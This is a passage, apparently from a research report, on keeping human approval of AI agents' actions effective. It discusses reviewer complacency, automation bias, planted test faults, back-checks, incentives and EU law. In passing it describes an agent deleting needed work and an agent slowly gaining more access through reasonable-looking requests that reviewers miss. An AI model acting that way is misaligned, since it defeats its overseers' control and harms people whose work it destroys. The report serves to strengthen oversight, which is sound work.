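Requiring a second reviewer makes each reviewer less responsible for the result. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 72% of faulty actions, as in the first example in this report. If two reviewers each kept up that rate and made unrelated mistakes, both would miss only 8% of faults (0.28 × 0.28), so together they would catch 92%. If each relaxed and caught only 36%, both would miss 41% (0.64 × 0.64), so together they would catch 59%. The pair does worse than the single reviewer if each catches less than about 47%.

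It can be sensible for a reviewer to relax when someone else is also checking. Earlier, a check was worth $0.40 to the reviewer and $20 to the organisation. If the other person will catch 72% of the faults anyway, those values fall to about $0.11 and $5.60. If the two would also split the blame for a miss, the value to the reviewer falls to about $0.06. The second check is still worth more to the organisation than the $3 it costs, but the reviewer has even less reason to do it properly.

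Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Dietlind Cymek tested for it in a 2018 experiment where people monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the system less, and the pairs caught no more of its failures than people working alone. Pairs in Skitka's flight task also did no better than individuals.

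People can also become less attentive when their partner is a robot. In 2023, Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked on boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. They found an average of 3.3 of the five defects that the robot had missed, while the people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about as long on the boards and looked at about as much of them, so the people working with the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they looked at.

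Social loafing is one explanation. Another is that the robot had marked many defects correctly, so the people working with it may have reasonably concluded that there wasn't much left to find. Either explanation should worry an organisation that adds an automated check before human review and expects its reviewers to catch as much as before.

### Feeling that the AI is responsible

People can also come to feel that the AI is responsible for the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked whether explanations from an AI encourage this. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI then gave its own answer, which was right only half the time because the researchers had altered its input. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

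People who held the AI more responsible for the outcome more often gave up a correct judgement for its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32), and so did people who trusted it more. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice, perhaps because they understood its answers well enough to spot mistakes.

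Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so increase automation bias. Their data support the link from responsibility to automation bias better than the link from explanations to responsibility. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible, and about the same with accepting wrong advice. With 200 people, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The researchers asked about responsibility after the task, so some participants may have followed the AI first and only afterwards held it responsible for the result.

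The result still gives organisations a reason to be careful with an agent's explanations. A reviewer who reads a clear account of why some branches are out of date may feel that someone has already thought about the deletion. Matschak and colleagues suggest adding a reminder such as "Final decision authority remains with you", but they didn't test it. A reviewer who saw this before every approval would probably stop noticing it within a month, much as people stop reading permission prompts. The researchers also suggest having people record their own judgement first, which would be harder to ignore.

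## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are checking?

A signature shows who approved an action, but not whether they looked at it first. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, classes human review as a control that needs testing like any other. The easiest test is to examine each reviewer's approval rate, response times and overrides of the AI, which most approval systems can already record. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging every override and the reason for it. Such a log helps people trace mistakes, but it is weak evidence that reviewers are taking care.

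### Approval rates, seconds and overrides

An organisation can learn little from approval rates when faults are rare. If 0.5% of actions are faulty, a perfect reviewer would typically approve 199 out of 200, and one who reads nothing would approve all 200.

Response times are only slightly more informative. Two seconds isn't long enough to read a 2,000-line change, but it may be long enough to see that a one-line command would wipe a server. A reviewer who takes ten minutes to approve an action could have spent nine of them on something else. Override counts are ambiguous too. If five actions in a thousand are faulty, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults and never blocks a safe action will block only four in a thousand, which looks like rubber-stamping.

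All three measures become less reliable once someone's bonus depends on them. If approvals in under ten seconds trigger a warning, a reviewer can open the request, look at their phone and approve it after eleven. If the target is to block 3% of actions, they can block 3% at random. A reviewer who did both would look careful by these two measures but miss about 97% of faults.

Closer monitoring doesn't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers recorded clicks, eye movements and heart signals as well as the results. Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.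 Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect and others saw the evidence but misread it, so an activity log would have shown all these participants reviewing the code.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, not just whether an approval step exists. To do that, an organisation has to know which actions were faulty. It can add some faulty actions to the review queue, or have somebody else recheck decisions that reviewers have already made.

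### Fake guns in real luggage

A planted fault is a harmless test item, with a known fault, that the organisation puts in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The idea is older than airport security. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports test their baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If the screener misses a fake, the machine displays a message saying so. Under European Union rules, screeners whose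 catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Planted faults could change a reviewer's incentives as well as measure their care. In the earlier dollar example, a check took $3 of effort and was worth only $0.40 to the reviewer. Suppose the organisation plants faults in 2% of the queue, and the reviewer ends up $250 better off for catching one than for missing it. The planted faults alone would then make an average check worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $250, or $4, which is more than the $3 of effort. With faults planted in only 1% of the queue, the difference between catching and missing one would have to be $500 to give the same result.

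Planted faults would also change how much evidence the reviewer wants before blocking. Under the private incentives assumed earlier, the evidence had to be about 40 times more likely from a faulty action than from a safe one. Planted faults lower that ratio to between 3 and 4, because faults are now about five times as common and missing one is worse for the reviewer. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a reviewer who looks equally hard would catch about 64% of faults, up from 20%. This works only if the reviewer can't tell planted faults from real ones.

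### What happened over four years at one airport

The largest of these evaluations, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Across nearly 1,200 of these tests, screeners who scored higher on planted images did better, and their odds of passing were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score.

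The planted images were easier to spot than the real objects, though. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items but scored higher on average on the planted images, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

The average catch rate on planted images rose over the four years, whereas reviewer drift would have lowered it. Part of the rise may be real improvement through experience, training or the selection of better staff. But the airport replaced as few as 10% of its stored images each year, so screeners may also have come to recognise them, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. They also couldn't tell how the screeners would have done without planted images, since everyone worked with them.

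A study of online workers gives more direct evidence that testing has to continue. The workers labelled data, for example by marking the objects in pictures, and some tasks had known answers that the workers saw afterwards. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained the quality of their work better than doing only one. Adding consequences, such as warnings and bonuses, improved quality further.

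### How many tests does it take?

A few planted faults are enough to identify a reviewer who has almost stopped checking, but not one who has only become less careful. The table shows how often reviewers would pass a short test and a long one.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Passes with at least 3 of 5 | Passes with at least 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | More than 99% |
| 60% | 68% | Less than 3% |
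| 13.6% | 2% | Practically never |

A reviewer as inattentive as the average Anthropic tester would almost certainly fail a test with five planted faults. But a reviewer who had slipped from catching 80% of faults to 60% would still pass two times out of three, and about one in 17 reviewers who still caught 80% would fail by chance.

The airport data suggest similar numbers. A test's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that screeners needed about 100 planted images each to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last. Screeners needed more images later because most were catching nearly everything, so their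 scores barely differed.

If a test is easy, even months of results can fail to show which reviewers perform better. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 screeners of cabin bags who caught almost all of the planted threat images. After seven months, the correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33. Among 74 screeners of hold luggage, who saw harder images, it reached 0.70 after one month. The hold system also used fixed images of whole bags, which made the test more uniform, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

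The screeners in Buser's study saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. A reviewer of 50 AI actions a day, 2% of them planted, would see one planted action a day and need about five months to reach 100. An organisation could detect drift much sooner by pooling reviewers' results. Twenty reviewers would see 100 planted faults in a week, which is enough to estimate their combined catch rate to within about eight percentage points. The Anthropic study pooled results in this way, because a single dangerous command is almost no help in judging one tester. With 1,053 of them, it could estimate the group's catch rate at 13.6%, to within about two points.

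### Blocking everything

Rewarding reviewers only for catching faults, planted or real, encourages them to block items without reading them unless the organisation also scores correct approvals. In the dollar example, a reviewer who blocked everything unread would earn $250 on 2% of items, or $5 per item. A careful reviewer would earn $4 per item and spend $3 of effort, leaving $1. Blocking everything pays better unless each wrong block costs the reviewer more than about $4. Complaints from colleagues may be enough of a deterrent, since the earlier example put their cost at $20 per wrong block. If a reviewer never hears from the people they delay, the organisation would need to penalise wrong blocks itself.

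Smaller differences in how readily reviewers block actions also distort the scores. Some of the cabin screeners never raised the alarm on bags without a planted image, while one did on 19% of them. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faults and blocks 1% of safe actions, while another catches 85% and blocks 19%. The second reviewer catches more faults only because they block more actions, and is worse at recognising faults. In the bell-curve model, they separate faulty actions from safe ones by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for the first reviewer.

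An alarm on a real bag isn't necessarily a mistake, because the bag may contain a real knife or too much liquid. For hold luggage, the system in Hofer and Schwaninger's study therefore planted harmless bags as well as dangerous ones, so the right answer was known for both. An organisation could likewise plant safe commands that look alarming, such as one to delete a folder the agent created a minute ago. Reviewers who block anything containing "delete" would lose points on these.

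### When reviewers recognise the test

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport to which software had added a threat. About a third looked wrong in some way. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might sit on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. When the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had at least one such problem, compared with 8% when it added the threat to a bag. Screeners who learn to look for signs of editing could score higher without getting better at finding real weapons.

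Realistic tests may be even harder to create for people who review an AI agent's actions, because each request is part of a longer piece of work. If a programmer has asked for a different button colour and the agent requests permission to delete the customer database, the programmer may well suspect a test. They will probably block the command, but that doesn't show they would notice a harmful command that seemed plausible.

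Reviewers can also warn each other about tests. Crowdsourcing companies, which pay many people online for small tasks, often mix in "gold questions" with known answers. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that let workers identify these questions by pooling what they had seen. The plug-in worked because the set of gold questions is always limited, and it still worked when the questions appeared in random order or were generated by a program. But workers who used it spent longer on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, so their work improved overall. Reviewers with a long queue might be less conscientious.

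Planted faults can make reviewers trust the organisation less. A reviewer who spends half an hour investigating a dangerous command may resent learning that it was fake. Secret tests could also make people feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. None of these studies measured that resentment. The organisation could probably limit it by telling reviewers that tests exist, as the airport did, and revealing each one immediately.

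Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can mislead screeners who only ever meet fake threats. Once the machine shows that nothing was planted, they may assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a reviewer might block a command, see no notice that it was a test, and conclude that they had raised a false alarm. This is one reason airports still need covert tests with real objects. Covert tests also cover parts of the job that planted images can't, such as searching bags by hand.

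The most serious limit is that an organisation can plant only the faults it has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because companies design agents to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. A reviewer might catch every planted deletion and still miss an agent that slowly gives itself more access through a series of reasonable-looking requests. Scores will also overstate how well reviewers catch faults if the planted ones are obvious, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who readily noticed visible failures often missed silent ones.

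### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

A back-check is a second, independent review of a random sample of decisions already made. It can reveal faults that nobody planned for, because the sample is real work. The best evidence on back-checks comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a test of a pollution-control reform, carried out with the state regulator in Gujarat, India.

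Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

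The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
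- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors reported that 7% of the plants outside the reform exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for 73% of these plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks. A reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. Similarly, a reviewer can avoid a warning about approvals made in under ten seconds by waiting eleven.

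Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, but some false reporting continued. Auditors under the reform still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, the plants in the reform also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be closed or lose their electricity once the regulator had accurate reports. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants outside the reform. Capping the top 1% of readings lowered the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

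### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the reform got all four. Duflo and colleagues did rule out some explanations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the reform. So neither better auditors joining the scheme nor auditors simply having more money can explain the result.

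The evidence that accuracy pay helped is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants in the reform was falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants stayed level. However, at about the same time, auditors also saw their first-year scores and the researchers reassigned auditors to plants. Either could have contributed to the jump.

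The evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own is more tentative. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also made unannounced back-checks at plants outside the reform. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked in this way reported more accurately at those plants afterwards, probably because they realised that their audits there could be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants had been able to keep choosing their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, and back-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent. Back-checks could also be a weak deterrent for a reviewer whose manager wants every request approved quickly.

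### Back-checks when faults are rare

In Gujarat, every back-check produced a number to compare with the auditor's, so even a visit to a clean plant showed whether the auditor had measured honestly. Most back-checks of AI approvals would be much less informative. If 0.5% of actions are faulty, a sample of 200 will contain about one faulty action. For the other 199, the second reviewer will usually agree with the first, whether or not the first reviewer checked anything.

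Back-checks are therefore a weak incentive by themselves. Suppose the organisation back-checks 20% of actions, and a back-check finds 80% of faults. If one in ten missed faults comes to light anyway, the organisation would trace about 24% of missed faults to the reviewer. With the $1,000 penalty in the original example, a check would then be worth $0.98 to the reviewer, up from $0.40 but still far below the $3 it costs. For checking to be worthwhile, the penalty would have to be about $3,100, which is less than half the $7,500 needed without back-checks but still a lot to take from someone for one mistake.

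An organisation could learn more from each back-check by asking reviewers to record something a second person can verify. For the branch deletion, they could record how many branches contain work that exists nowhere else. If the first reviewer wrote "none" and the second finds three, the organisation has learned something about the first reviewer's care, even if nobody needed those branches. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer before checking. The sample should also include blocked actions, because otherwise reviewers could avoid trouble by refusing anything doubtful.

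### Choosing between the two

| | Planted faults | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Creating realistic items and replacing them | A second person's time for every item in the sample |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Usually days (a median of 10 in Gujarat) |
| Faults they can reveal | Kinds that somebody thought to plant | Any kind that the second reviewer can recognise |
| Main weakness | Reviewers may recognise the tests | The sample contains few real faults |

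Planting faults is a much cheaper way to measure catch rates than back-checking real actions. To see how reviewers handled 100 real faults, the organisation would have to back-check about 20,000 actions, which would cost $60,000 at $3 each. Creating 100 planted faults would cost $5,000 even at $50 each. However, *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) notes that test items with known answers can be difficult and costly to obtain, and that they give workers extra tasks to do. The organisation would also have to replace any planted faults that reviewers had learned to recognise.

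Feedback from a back-check comes too late to stop the action, but sometimes early enough to repair the damage. Its quality also depends on the second reviewer. Two people who rely on the same misleading summary will make the same mistake, and colleagues may be reluctant to report each other. Even in Gujarat, where the back-checkers came from separate institutions, Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

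But back-checks can measure how often the agent's real actions are faulty, which planted faults can't. Suppose the organisation back-checks a random 2,000 of the agent's proposed actions, at a cost of about $6,000, and finds eight faults. If back-checks catch 80% of faults, the true rate is probably about 0.5%, and plausibly anywhere from 0.2% to 1%. A $3 check is worth making at any rate in that range. If the 2,000 back-checks found no faults, the organisation would have to consider whether reviewing these actions was worth people's time.

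## How should incentives for people who approve AI actions be designed?

If planted faults or back-checks show that reviewers have stopped checking, the remedy depends on why they stopped. A bonus won't help reviewers who have half a minute for each request, and extra time won't stop a manager from complaining about every block. The size of the queue is a sensible place to start, because incentives can't produce more careful reviews than fit into the working week.

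### A thousand requests a week

Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 requests a week and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 50 hours, more than one person's working week. The company can hire a second reviewer, let the first one check less carefully, or send fewer requests for human review.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours sending people fewer actions to approve. It argues that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and that human decisions should come at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

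We can use the earlier numbers to estimate what this could gain. The agents make 1,000 requests a week, so if 0.5% are faulty, that is five faulty requests. A careful check finds 80% of faults, and a missed one costs $5,000 on average. Suppose most of that harm comes from a few kinds of action, so that a missed fault costs $23,000 among the 200 most consequential requests and $500 among the other 800.

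| Plan | Hours a week | Time per request | Average loss prevented a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 carefully | 50 | 3 minutes | $20,000 |
| Check all 1,000 quickly, catching 40% of faults | 10 | 36 seconds | $10,000 |
| Check the top 200 carefully | 10 | 3 minutes | $18,400 |

Checking the other 800 carefully would prevent another $1,600 of harm, but it would take 40 hours and cost $2,400 at $60 an hour. A reviewer who rushed through all 1,000 in ten hours would need to catch about 74% of faults to prevent as much harm as one who checked the top 200 carefully.

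The shorter queue also leaves time for four planted faults, which take another 12 minutes. The 200 real requests contain about one fault a week, so the reviewer would now see about five instead of one. The queue is about 40 requests a day over five days, which should limit fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, rotating people between tasks and splitting long periods of oversight into shifts.

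The plan's weak point is how the 200 requests are chosen. A filter could easily class "clean up old branches" as routine. If it put a quarter of the expensive faults among the other 800 requests, the careful review would prevent $13,800 of harm a week instead of $18,400. The company could test the filter by having someone spend an hour each week checking a random 20 of those 800. The checker would rarely find a real fault, but could estimate how much damage a mistake in each request would have done, and so find out whether the filter was classing high-stakes requests as routine.

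Sorting requests one by one also misses harm that builds up over several requests, as when an agent slowly gives itself more access. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person then reviews all the changes together. This suits file edits that someone can undo, but it would be too late to stop the branches from being deleted.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* would let organisations relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate their reliability. That is reasonable, but a company's own approvals are weak evidence of reliability, because reviewers who have stopped reading will approve faulty actions too. Independent checks are better evidence, but they take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is faulty, the company would have to check about 3,000 random actions and find no faults. At three minutes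 each, that takes 150 hours, even if the checks never miss a fault.

Protecting review time has some of the strongest field evidence of any of these choices, since patent examiners granted more applications each time a promotion cut their review hours. But nobody has established how long reviewing an agent's request takes, and the three minutes used here is only an assumption. A company could find out by planting similar faults in requests and giving reviewers different time limits. Spatola similarly recommends that government agencies evaluate whether careful scrutiny is realistic under time pressure. Setting aside ten hours a week would probably be better than allowing exactly three minutes per request, because an unusual request may need twenty minutes.

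### The power to say no

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning they can change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation to see what to do. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

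Bonuses and penalties mainly affect intentions, so they do little to help someone who can't see which branches a command will delete. On this account, a person who fails to meet even one of the other three conditions isn't morally responsible for the outcome, so punishing them would be unfair as well as useless.

Reviewers need real causal power over the AI's actions. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Letting reviewers block an action is much the same if a manager reverses the block within the hour. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than people who had one. This is evidence about how people feel and doesn't show that they would check less, but a reviewer who thinks their decision makes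 no difference has little reason to spend three minutes on it.

A reviewer with full authority to block actions may still be worse off for using it. In the earlier threshold example, a wrong block cost the reviewer $20 in complaints and annoyance, and a reviewer who followed those incentives caught 20% of faults. If the company cut that cost to $5, perhaps by sending complaints to someone else and leaving block counts out of appraisals, the reviewer's best threshold would fall from a likelihood ratio of about 40 to about 10. The reviewer would then catch 44% of faults, but would wrongly block 1.6% of safe actions instead of 0.2%. This change requires no bonus and no extra checking, though real people adjust less neatly than the reviewer in the model.

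Paperwork can also act as a penalty for overriding a system. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report for each override may let a doubtful output through because they don't think they could explain the override well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. Such a rule might prevent careless overrides of a good algorithm, but it gives reviewers who already approve too much another reason to approve. A company could keep a record without this side effect by letting people block an action with one click and pick a reason from a short list.

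Some researchers would rather make the job more satisfying. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on theories of work design, suggests that motivating work could make people more likely to have the right intentions. Sterz and colleagues add that a badly designed job can lead people to override a system just to feel needed. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source tested whether a better job leads reviewers to catch more faults.

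### Questions about a random few

The evidence for asking reviewers how they decided is mixed. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight task, people who had to answer for their accuracy checked an automated aid more. But in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, having to justify randomly chosen judgements made no difference to accuracy. Questions will probably work best if a reviewer who hadn't examined the action would struggle to answer them, and if the person asking checks the answers.

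In the weekly example, someone could ask the reviewer about ten of the 200 decisions, chosen at random before anyone knows how they turned out. At five minutes each, this takes 50 minutes. Random selection also makes the questions less threatening, because being asked about a decision doesn't imply that it was wrong.

The company should be as likely to question a block as an approval. If a reviewer blocks 20 requests in a week and approves 180, and the company asks about five of each, each block has a 25% chance of being questioned and each approval less than 3%. The reviewer could then avoid most of the questions by approving more. Asking about 5% of each group, or one block and nine approvals, removes that incentive. One block a week won't reveal much about wrong blocks, but planting safe commands that look alarming can help reveal more. The penalties for wrong decisions need not be equal,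 since a missed fault can cost the organisation 100 times as much as a wrong block.

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to reward high-quality oversight and to watch for signs that it is getting worse. One sign is review time that doesn't increase when the agent's actions become more complex. Another, which they propose themselves, is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people will game any measure that becomes a target.

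These aims conflict, because a company can't reward good oversight without judging performance. Mitchell and colleagues leave the problem to further research. One compromise is to use timing data only to decide when someone needs a break or a smaller queue, and to base rewards on catching planted faults and on verified answers. Those are harder to fake than timing data, since the easiest way to catch a well-made planted fault is to look for faults.

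### Who controls the targets?

A reviewer may have conflicting duties even if nobody pays them to approve. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must find the best job candidates and also make sure the hiring software is fair. If the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, doing one duty well means doing the other badly. A programmer who wants the clean-up finished and must also approve it has the same conflict.

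The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have reviewers report to someone who doesn't gain from fast approvals. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest included appointing them independently. But at the American bank, defaults rose even though a branch manager with no stake in the bonuses sat on every loan committee. An independent manager probably helps only if they have the time and information to disagree.

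Independence also has drawbacks. A reviewer from outside the team may not know that a folder has no backup. A reviewer who reports to a security team that gets the blame for every breach may block too much. A programmer working alone has nobody to report to.

Even an independent reviewer depends on whoever sets the workload. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every deletion on a shared server. A manager who raises the target from 20 reviews an hour to 40 cuts the time for each from three minutes to 90 seconds without changing the rule. Losing a colleague, gaining a speed bonus or taking on the requests of ten more agents could have a similar effect. Changes like these are an easy way to weaken the approval step, because the people responsible for the written rule may never hear about them.

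A company could prevent this by treating any change to reviewers' targets, pay, staffing or queue as a change to the approval rule. The team that gains from speed could propose a change, but someone who answers for the losses from bad approvals, such as the head of risk, would decide. That person would record the reason and compare the catch rate for planted faults before and after. With 20 reviewers who each see four planted faults a week, a fall from 80% to 60% would probably be visible within a week or two, whereas the American bank took about a year to notice its rising defaults. In an emergency, a manager could raise the target for a few days, provided the old one returned automatically.

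No experiment has compared different ways of controlling reviewers' targets, so this is an inference from the harm that new targets and pay have done elsewhere. It also has a precedent in political theory, in the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that people can trust democracies because democracies institutionalise distrust. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all guard against officials misusing their positions.

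Some legal scholars want to build the same distrust into AI oversight by limiting how long an auditor can serve, having groups make decisions, allowing appeals and publishing how well overseers perform. These safeguards can interfere with each other. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on the companies they check, but it removes people just as they have learned how the system works. Group decisions can correct one person's bias, but they let each member leave the checking to the others.

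### Should organisations have to prove that review works?

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that they assume people can do this, although most research suggests that people can't do it reliably. He also argues that such policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and giving their owners someone to blame.

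Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

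Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could do so. Researchers would test the oversight with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring the overseers afterwards.

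Continued monitoring matters most for catching reviewer drift, because a team could pass a laboratory test in January and be approving everything by June. Public approval makes less sense for a software company's internal tools, but the company could still require evidence of an adequate catch rate before relying on human reviewers. Measuring catch rates works best where people agree on what counts as a fault. They will usually agree that an agent shouldn't delete a live database, but may not agree on whether a hiring decision was fair.

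Mitchell and colleagues are more hopeful that better tools and working conditions can make oversight effective. Green thinks such measures may help but doubts they can fix the underlying problem, which is that organisations adopt algorithms because they outperform people and then ask people to correct them. Green's objection applies less to agents' permission requests than to predictions about crime or child neglect, because a programmer who writes code much more slowly than an agent may still know that a colleague needs those branches.

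The disagreement matters less if organisations check the results. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures but report no experiment that tests them together, and adopting them all would be expensive. A company that follows Green's requirement can keep the measures that raise its reviewers' catch rate and drop the others.

### When reviewers report their own mistakes

Harsher penalties for missed faults give reviewers more reason to check, but also to hide the faults they discover after approving an action. Suppose a reviewer realises, an hour after approving a command, that it has deleted a colleague's work. In the original example, someone traces one missed fault in ten to the reviewer, who then loses $1,000. Admitting the mistake would cost the reviewer $1,000, while staying silent would cost $100 on average. Silence therefore saves the reviewer $900 on average, even though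 the work could still be recovered if they spoke up.

Aviation has dealt with the same problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

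The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report mistakes and close calls in confidence. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

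Protection and punishment support each other here. The waiver is worth having only because the FAA does punish violations that it discovers for itself.

A similar promise to reviewers would probably make them only slightly less careful. Suppose they later notice one in five of the faults they missed and, once protected, report every one they notice. The organisation would then hear about 28% of missed faults instead of 10%. The reviewer's average loss from a missed fault would fall from $100 to $80, so the value of a check to the reviewer would fall from 40 cents to 32. Both values are far below the $3 of effort that a check takes, so the promise would hardly change reviewers' behaviour. The organisation would also have a better chance of restoring the deleted work.

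The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots often know when they have strayed from their assigned altitude, but a reviewer who approves a command unread may never find out that it was faulty. So protected reporting can't replace planted faults and back-checks, which reveal mistakes that nobody noticed. Reports are also a poor measure of how common mistakes are, because a rise may only mean that people are more willing to report them. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but so much else changed that it is hard to say how much the reporting system contributed.

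When a reviewer misses a planted fault, the choice is again between punishment and help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a rotation or retraining. That seems right for the first few misses, since even a reviewer who catches 80% of faults will miss one in five. Someone who keeps missing obvious faults after rest and training should probably do a different job.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent that deletes branches would usually fall into neither category.

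Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may be responsible for some of the necessary measures.

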